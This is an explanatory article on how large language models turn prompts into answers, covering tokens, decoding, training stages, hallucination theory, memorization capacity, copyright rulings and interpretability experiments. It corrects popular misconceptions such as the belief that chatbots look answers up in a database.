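# Correcting collective misconceptions about how language models work

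## How a prompt becomes an answer, and where misunderstandings arise

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around these models. Some people who use, study or regulate chatbots believe, for instance, that a chatbot looks up its answers, or that its account of its own reasoning describes what happened inside it. Some beliefs like these are wrong, and researchers have held them as well as casual users. Other researchers have published corrections, a few of which went too far. Separating the true part of such a belief from the false part requires some knowledge of the steps between a typed question and a written reply, because many of the mistakes come from confusing one step with another.

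### From text to a next-token distribution

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), introduces the subject with the prompt "So long and thanks for". Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly one token each, while words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, the 12 words of a German title by Einstein become 27 tokens. Each token has an index number, and from this point on the model handles only numbers.

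The model replaces each index number with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, called the token's embedding. Training gives tokens with similar uses similar lists ("sweet" is nearer to "honey" than to "soup"). The lists then pass through the layers of the network. In the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, a layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the list at "for" can include information about "thanks" and "long". The feedforward component works on each position separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict a stream running up through the layers at each position, with every component adding its output to the stream.

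A hidden state, or internal representation, is the list of numbers at a given layer and token position. Even a short prompt produces many hidden states, none of which is text. The network computes them using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. The hidden states change with each prompt, while the weights stay the same.

To predict the next token the model uses the final hidden state at the last position, here the one at "for". One more set of weights (the "unencoder layer" in the course slides of Stanford (2025)) turns that hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. For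 a token w with score u(w),

p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four tokens and assumed scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

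### Choosing a token

The model has now assigned probabilities to four tokens, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 could select "all" if it is below .44, "the" from .44 to .77, "your" from .77 to .92, and "that" above .92, so a draw of .60 gives "the". Sampling therefore picks a token other than "all" about 56 times out of 100, even though the hidden state, scores and probabilities are the same as in greedy decoding.

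Neither method works well in its pure form. Greedy text is generic and tends to repeat itself. Pure sampling goes wrong for a less obvious reason: a real vocabulary has a long tail of odd tokens, each very improbable, whose probabilities add up to enough that one of them comes out every so often and derails the sentence. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, which divides every score before softmax. Low values sharpen the distribution and high values flatten it. For the same four scores:

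| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

Jurafsky and Martin add that greedy decoding, given the same model and the same context, will always generate exactly the same string. That holds for the mathematics but often fails for the services people use. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that hosted models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy. It attributes this mainly to server load. A service processes many users' prompts together in batches, and as the batch size changes, so does the rounding in the arithmetic. This shifts the tokens' scores very slightly, which can swap the order of two tokens that are almost tied. The different answers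 therefore come from the computation of the scores, not from random sampling, as a user would naturally assume.

The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the token after "So long and thanks for all" is "the" with probability .77, "your" with .17 and "our" with .04. If "your" were drawn instead of "the", the model would compute different distributions for the tokens that follow. The process repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. A reply of five hundred tokens therefore results from five hundred successive choices, and someone who reads one reply has seen one sample from a very large set of possible replies.

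### Where the weights come from

Training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the real text so far, and the training software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. In the four-token example, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Llama 3.1's pretraining covered more than 15 trillion tokens.

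A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", an early GPT model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity, which was a plausible continuation but not an answer. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The model is still trained to predict tokens, but only the response tokens count towards the loss.

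Next comes preference alignment, in which people or other models compare two candidate replies and training raises the probability of the preferred one. When people make the comparisons, developers often call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preferred reply need not be good; it seems to be enough that it is better than the rejected one. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer is false. Their August 2026 draft adds another stage that was missing from the overview in their January draft, reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics where software can check the answer.

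All of these stages change the same weights. People often talk as if the later training put a layer of politeness and refusals on top of a neutral model that remains intact underneath. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) lists this as one of the misconceptions in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. He argues that there is no such layer to remove, and that the model wasn't neutral before the later training either, because pretraining already carries over the norms and omissions of its data.

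Lin's test case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers watch prompts and replies and can overwrite an answer about a topic such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Those filters can be removed without changing the model, but part of the censorship is in the weights and remains when somebody downloads them. Outside groups have since retrained or edited the weights so that the model answers such questions while largely keeping its benchmark scores. Lin takes this to show that the later training is neither a mask nor an unchangeable essence. That seems right, but it also limits how strongly one can state the correction, because later training can be reversed to a considerable degree. Reversing it requires changing the weights again, which can have side effects, rather than switching off a component.

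### Weights, prompt and product

The filters in DeepSeek's app belong to the deployed system, the product around the model. A deployed system shapes the answer from the first step, because it usually adds text to what the user typed before the model receives it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks a chatbot who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Before the question, the product adds a short system prompt that tells the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer concisely and correctly, and then a marker that opens the user's turn. The full text is 29 tokens long, and the user's question makes up eight of them. Real system prompts are far longer; the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens.

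Many products also let the model call other programs. The model generates tokens that stand for an action, such as a search with a query. The product then runs the search and adds the results to the prompt as text. The model is still predicting tokens, but the added text can change the quality of its answers considerably. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Because this comparison involves different models, it does not isolate the effect of the tools. Lin also cites a comparison of GPT-4 with and without retrieved text in its prompt, which isolates the effect better. On FreshQA, a set of questions that require up-to-date facts, adding the text raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0%.

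Lin separates three kinds of memory that can supply information for an answer. Parametric memory is what the weights encode, which he describes as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text in the current prompt, including the conversation so far and anything the product has retrieved. External memory is what the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and documents.

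Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is a vegetarian, and on Friday, in a new conversation, gets a recipe without meat. The model's weights are the same on both days. On Monday, the fact was in the prompt. If it influenced Friday's recipe, the product must have saved a note and added it to the new prompt. Without such storage, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, what the model picked up from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

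Worked examples inside a prompt often improve a model's answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, which people can confuse with training, but the examples change only the context and the hidden states, not the weights. Examples with wrong answers can still help, which suggests that examples mostly convey the task and the format. The confusion with training is familiar enough that *PatchLens* (2026), a study that adapts research tools for lay audiences, has a quiz question about it. One of the wrong options is that three examples in a prompt permanently update the weights for all future users.

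Neither "it learns from me" nor "it forgets everything" accounts for the fact that a company may keep conversation logs and use them to train a later model. A remark a user makes on Monday could then affect that model's weights. Whether this happens depends on the product's data policy, so it can't be determined from knowledge of how transformers work.

### Folk theories and misconceptions

Few users think about any of this, and they do well enough with a rougher explanation. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a technology works that guides how people use and judge it. The term carries no judgement on who holds the theory; Lin stresses that a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants took flattering or authoritative replies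 as attempts to persuade them. Others said of similar behaviour that the system was merely predicting text. The explanation participants favoured affected how readily they recognised manipulation.

Some folk theories began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of scale, data sources and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models string together linguistic forms without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. "A blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy about compression. According to Lin, these phrases became folk theories when people used them beyond their original scope, as general descriptions of what a language model is.

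A folk theory of how a model works may serve people perfectly well. A misconception, as used here, is a belief that confuses two distinct things about a model and so leads to a false inference, even if part of the belief is true. This excludes loose talk that misleads nobody and factual errors that don't confuse two things, such as getting a model's release date wrong.

Lin proposes four distinctions that people commonly blur:

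- **Training objective and deployed system.** That a model learned by predicting tokens does not fix what a product with tools, retrieval and later training can do.
- **Distribution and sample.** Bland answers do not show that the model holds only an average of the internet, because low temperature, cautious system prompts and preference training all push towards blandness.
- **Parametric, contextual and external memory.** "It remembers me" and "it remembers nothing" both overlook the question of where the information sits.
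- **Competence and agency.** Doing a task well is one thing, and having beliefs, intentions or responsibility is another.

A tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might itself be responsible.

This framework comes from a single author, Lin, whose Perspective in *PNAS Nexus* is an argued essay with no new data. Lin applies the framework to publishers' AI policies but doesn't measure how often people make the errors it describes. He argues that dismissive descriptions ("just autocomplete") lead people to underrate both what the systems can do and the risks of their unreliability and misuse, while humanlike descriptions lead people to treat fluent prose as evidence of a mind and draw debate towards the rights of machines. His list of six misconceptions leans slightly towards the dismissive kind. Three are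 dismissive slogans, two are pairs of opposite errors, and one, the belief in a removable filter, is neither dismissive nor humanlike.

The distinctions also differ in how well supported they are. Readers can check those about systems, samples and memory by looking at the parts of a product, but the distinction between competence and agency rests on a contested view. Lin states that current models lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but he writes in his conclusion that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or possess agency. A reader who disagrees with him about minds can still accept the other distinctions.

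The scheme is also a little too coarse for claims about what happens inside a model. Lin goes from the weights to the distribution to the sampled text, with no separate step for hidden states, which are mostly what researchers work with when they try to explain a model's behaviour. The sentence "the model knows who wrote *The Origin of Species*" could mean that training left weights that make the right name likely across many phrasings of the question, or that someone could read "Darwin" off a hidden state while the model processes the prompt. It could also mean that "Charles" has a high probability in the next-token distribution, that the name appeared in the output once, or that the product found the answer by searching the web. Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a name can have a probability of 0.4 and not appear, or it can appear because a search put it in the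 prompt. To judge whether a claim about a language model is true, one first has to know whether it is about the weights, a hidden state, the distribution, the output or the deployed system.

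## "It looks the answer up in a database"

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question. The most popular choice, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human writes each answer in the background. Only 28% chose the option closest to the truth, that it guesses what words should come next based on patterns it learned.

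The institute wrote mainly about attitudes to AI but published its full dataset, which Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?* Experience with chatbots made no visible difference. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. Answers to another question suggest where the database idea comes from. Asked how such systems learn to write, 39% said that they read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Anyone who believes the last of these has good reason to think that the system looks its answers up in a database.

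The wording probably pushed the 45% up. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option, which can attract many people. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 34% got it right and 48% said they weren't sure. "Guessing" is also an unflattering word for a tool that often gives correct answers, while "looking up the exact answer" sounds competent. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a quiz with more neutral options: predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines or following strict rules. Searchlight's question had no option for web search, so a respondent who had watched ChatGPT search the web may have picked the database as the closest option.

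Better wording doesn't remove the confusion, though. The quiz in *PatchLens* specifies a chatbot that cannot search, and the 61 non-expert participants took it right after one of two interactive tutorials on how models generate text. One tutorial group still answered only 57% of all items correctly, and the other 67%. Distinguishing "the model produced X" from "the model retrieved X" was among the PatchLens group's weakest topics, but only one question covered it.

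Newer surveys cover related topics. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI; 29% named chatbots and 3% search engines. The question measures what people associate with AI, and someone who thinks of chatbots first could still believe that they look answers up in a database.

Mishra worries that people who believe in lookup will trust answers too much. That is plausible, but his own figures suggest that the belief and the trust are only loosely connected. About 51% of respondents knew that these systems can make things up, but only 28% chose next-word guessing as the way they produce answers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 23% of the sample knew about fabrication and still chose a wrong explanation.

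### How weights hold a fact

Researchers have used similar language. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) credits a 2019 paper with first demonstrating that pretrained models serve as implicit knowledge bases. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a model without web access can supply many correct facts, which must come from its weights. But the weights don't store facts the way a database does.

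A database stores a record under a key, and a query returns either the record or nothing. A language model has no record for Einstein's birthday. Each time a sentence in the pretraining text mentions the date, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the date more probable after similar words. Every other sentence changes the same weights too. After enough mentions in enough phrasings, the right date is highly probable however someone asks. The fact is then a tendency of the whole calculation, so nobody can look it up, correct it or delete it as a separate entry.

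PatchLens shows part of that calculation by translating a model's hidden states into the tokens closest to them as the model processes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the hidden state at the word "Tower" is closest to "France", with "Paris" third. The answer takes shape over many layers, and an experimenter can alter it partway through. Copying the hidden state at "Tower" into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's prediction from Rome to Paris.

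A more practical difference is that a database query can return nothing when the fact is missing, whereas a language model always produces a next token, because softmax gives every token some probability. The model can produce "I don't know", but that is also a string of tokens with its own probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

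False citations arise in the same way. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each, without searching the web, gave the wrong title and year. ChatGPT's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which sounds like a computer science dissertation. Training text contains many bibliographic records, so a model learns their form well. But the title of a particular dissertation appears rarely, and other records don't help to predict it. The model generates a title in which each token is probable given the ones before it, and no step checks the result against a list of real dissertations. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Courts responded with disclosure and certification orders, and Lin notes that some regulate "AI use" in general rather than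 the specific risk of made-up sources.

### OpenAI's explanation of hallucination

A hallucination is a confident answer that isn't true. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces these errors for statistical reasons, and that the way developers grade models helps the errors persist.

The argument about pretraining compares writing with judging. Take a set of plausible strings, some valid (V) and some errors (E), and suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Any model can double as a judge: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Now test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid strings from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The proof shows that

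error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ.

For birthdays, the term |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings it classifies as valid and the probability those strings have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. So wherever a judge cannot tell true strings from false ones, the model will write false ones, even though its training data contained none.

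Birthdays are the extreme case, because they follow no pattern. Here the result depends on singletons, questions whose answer occurs exactly once among N training examples. If singletons make up a share sr of the examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a rounded version for very large N. With δ at zero, the formula gives about 19% for a billion training examples and only 8% for a million. The singletons also need not be the facts that the model gets wrong. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, their share estimates how often a new question will concern something that never appeared in the training data.

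Kalai and colleagues describe a program that falls outside the theorem. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of language. Searchlight found that 45% of its respondents thought chatbots work roughly this way. If chatbots did, people would be right to trust them.

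Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but it does so only partly, which Kalai and colleagues blame on benchmarks. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that abstains has none, so the guesser ranks higher over thousands of questions. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p exceeds t. The penalty is 9 points for a target of 0.9 and 3 points for 0.75, although the paper prints 2 for the latter.

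Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The claim about grading combines a proof about ideal test-takers with a survey of benchmarks, and neither shows how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed. Benchmarks also may not be the main cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes hallucination to preference training, because human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change those preferences. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less but that ChatGPT still hallucinates.

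Another objection concerns truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, a fact is anything the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if and only if it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, true or not. The 2025 paper instead divides strings into valid ones and errors, but it has to assume that the training text contains no errors. Real web text contains many, and a model that repeats a popular myth is reproducing its data faithfully. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that an incorrect answer need not come from guessing, and that some answers marked wrong are correct but missing from the test's answer key.

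Kalai and colleagues accept that language models' wrong answers have several causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The difficulty was that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters, not that it lacked a fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working first, spelled the word and correctly counted one D.

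Language models produce true and false answers by the same procedure, so some critics say that models always hallucinate. This is a useful reply to anyone who imagines a lookup that occasionally fails. However, researchers can partly predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer will be wrong, so true and false answers do differ inside the model. The pretraining argument explains errors about rare, arbitrary facts such as birthdays and dissertation titles well, but it is unknown what share of everyday errors it explains.

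### What a model can store

The belief in lookup is partly right about chatbot products, many of which now search the web for some answers. This can work very well. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that retrieves and combines full scientific papers, which reached 85.2% precision on a test of the research literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week per set of questions. The model still writes the reply token by token from what the search returned, so it can cite a real source and summarize it wrongly.

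The belief is also partly right about weights, because models can reproduce some of their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much models can store. They had to separate memorized text from text that a model can work out, since a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum was not in its training data. They therefore trained small models on random sequences, which a model can predict only if it has stored them.

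Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. A trained model's probabilities can be used to compress a sequence, and the higher the probability the model assigns to it, the fewer bits the compressed version needs. The total number of bits saved across all sequences is the amount the model has stored. As the datasets grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 random sequences.

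Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, its weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over the training text, that is 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens or so. If a token averages four characters, the text takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the storage capacity. (Morris and colleagues put the text at around 7 terabytes, which would be less than half a byte per token and looks too small. Even then it would be about 1,900 times the capacity.)

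The figure of 3.6 comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to 8 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 400. It also depends on the method. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got 0.78 to 0.83. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the comparison:

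| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters | 60 TB of text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.8 GB | 77,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 GB | 30,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 17,000 |
| Every bit of a 32-bit weight | 32 | 32 GB | 1,900 |

The last row is an upper limit that needs no experiment, since a file cannot hold more information than its own size. Even compressed tenfold, the training text would be far too large to fit, so a model of this size cannot store all or even most of it. Facts also take up a lot of room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model of about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

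### Whole books in the weights

A model can still contain copies of some texts, although people sometimes conclude otherwise from such calculations. The calculations give only an average, and a model can store some texts in much more detail than others. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and is as unpredictable as the random sequences, at 11 bits a token. Storing it would take 1.1 million bits, about 0.004% of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model therefore has plenty of room for some books, provided that it stores almost nothing of most others.

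In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in models whose weights anyone can download. Even the largest models had memorized little of most of the books tested. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much more of a few famous ones. For about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it would reproduce a passage of 50 tokens word for word at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the share was 0.13%. In later work on the same model, they recovered almost the whole *Harry Potter* book nearly verbatim.

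Fame probably matters because the web repeats famous text. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their real-text data, and when the datasets were large enough, their models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. That is good evidence about text that occurs once, but not about a bestseller that thousands of pages quote. A model's failure to reproduce a passage also doesn't show that the passage was missing from its training data. In some of their tests, one could tell quite reliably whether a passage had been in the training data, even though the model never reproduced any.

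In the best-known comparison for what a model stores, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Writing in *The New Yorker* in February 2023, he described a photocopier that made a sharp copy of a floor plan but wrongly gave three rooms the same area, because it had stored similar-looking patches of the page only once. The comparison explains hallucination well and conveys how much the weights must lose. It fits less well in two respects. JPEG compression treats all parts of a picture by the same rule, while a language model can keep one novel almost intact and next to nothing of another. A compressed picture also contains only what was in the original, whereas a model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

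### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025 two courts ruled on what this means for copyright, and their rulings look contradictory. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts but reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even if the parameters only express probabilities. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

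A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works.

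Different evidence explains much of the difference in outcome. GEMA could show the court its lyrics coming out of the model. Getty did not argue that the weights held copies of its photographs; it argued that making the model had involved copying, and that this was enough. Neither ruling settles whether weights in general contain copies, and the findings of Cooper and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the model and the work. Both were first-instance decisions. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to take the point about infringing copies to the Court of Appeal.

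### Learning from every chat, or remembering nothing

Users also disagree about how much of what they write a chatbot stores. Lin describes two opposite beliefs, that the assistant is like an ever-growing diary that learns from each conversation and that it generates every reply in isolation.

The PatchLens tutorial lets people test what a model without added storage remembers, using the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". The model completes the sentence with a colour, although nobody has told it one. Three participants wrote their own versions, including "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". A fluent reply can look like memory, but it is the same kind of guess as a model's answer about Kalai's birthday.

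Even when a company trains a later model on its chat logs, the storage figures suggest that a remark made once among trillions of tokens will usually leave too little trace for anyone to recover. But these figures are averages, so a particular remark might still be recoverable, especially if the user has repeated it in many conversations.

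## "It only predicts the next word"

Unlike most respondents in the Searchlight poll, people who know more about the technology describe a chatbot as predicting the next word. This is accurate, since a language model returns only a next-token distribution at each step. But some critics, including researchers, wrongly conclude that nothing inside the model represents what the text is about, and that the model can't prepare a word before writing it. That doesn't follow, because the description covers only the model's output, not its hidden states. Researchers have been able to test the conclusion by experiment since 2022.

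### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known academic argument for this kind of scepticism in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the form, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

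In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but in time it learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any object.

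The octopus argument is about what words refer to. The octopus might still have worked out a great deal about how the conversations are structured, so it doesn't follow that a model trained on text stores only which words tend to follow which. Experiments can address that further claim. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the worry that good performance comes from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process that produced the text.

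*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, introduced the parrot comparison a year after the octopus one. Much of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy large models consume and web datasets too big to document. But according to Lin, journalists, critics and researchers now use "stochastic parrots", like "glorified autocomplete", to declare what these systems are. Lin replies that a product with tools can do more than the training objective suggests, but this doesn't address the belief about the model itself. The experiments below all used models without tools.

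### A board the model never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. A player must place a disc that traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs across the board. Li and his co-authors trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The training data included neither the rules nor any sign that the tokens stood for squares on a grid.

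After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them all. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, and the copy's error rate was 0.02%.

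They then looked for the board in the hidden states using a probe, which is a small separate classifier. The probe predicted from a single hidden state whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues picked one square at a time, adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the model finish its calculation. The model's predictions were then mostly legal on the altered board, as they should be if it uses this internal board to choose moves. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board.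 In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors. A model that had stored only which moves tend to follow which would have had no basis for its predictions in those cases.

Oddly, linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, got more than 20% of squares wrong, and only more flexible probes could be used to recover the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model always predicts a move for whoever plays next, and it encodes each disc as belonging to that player or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". This also made the intervention much simpler.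 Adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states could turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, with 0.10 errors per position. Adding the list for "empty" erased a disc.

These experiments refute the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics, but they don't refute Bender and Koller. A list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so everything about this small world can be worked out from the form. English text doesn't determine the real world in that way, and nothing in Othello-GPT's training connected the token C5 with a disc on a table. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout with an unsupervised method. As they say, this is considerably stronger evidence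 than before, but it is still limited to Othello.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers did similar experiments on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024), a commercial model that writes ordinary English. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often become active for a recognisable concept such as a word or a rhyme. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model produced a given text, then tested these by changing the activity of features in the original model.

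In one prompt, Lindsey and his co-authors asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before finding a rhyme for the end.

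When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. Steering from any other position did not change the ending. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, after a first line that ended in "gentle light", the model wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". The injected word broke the rhyme, but the model wrote a sensible sentence that led to it.

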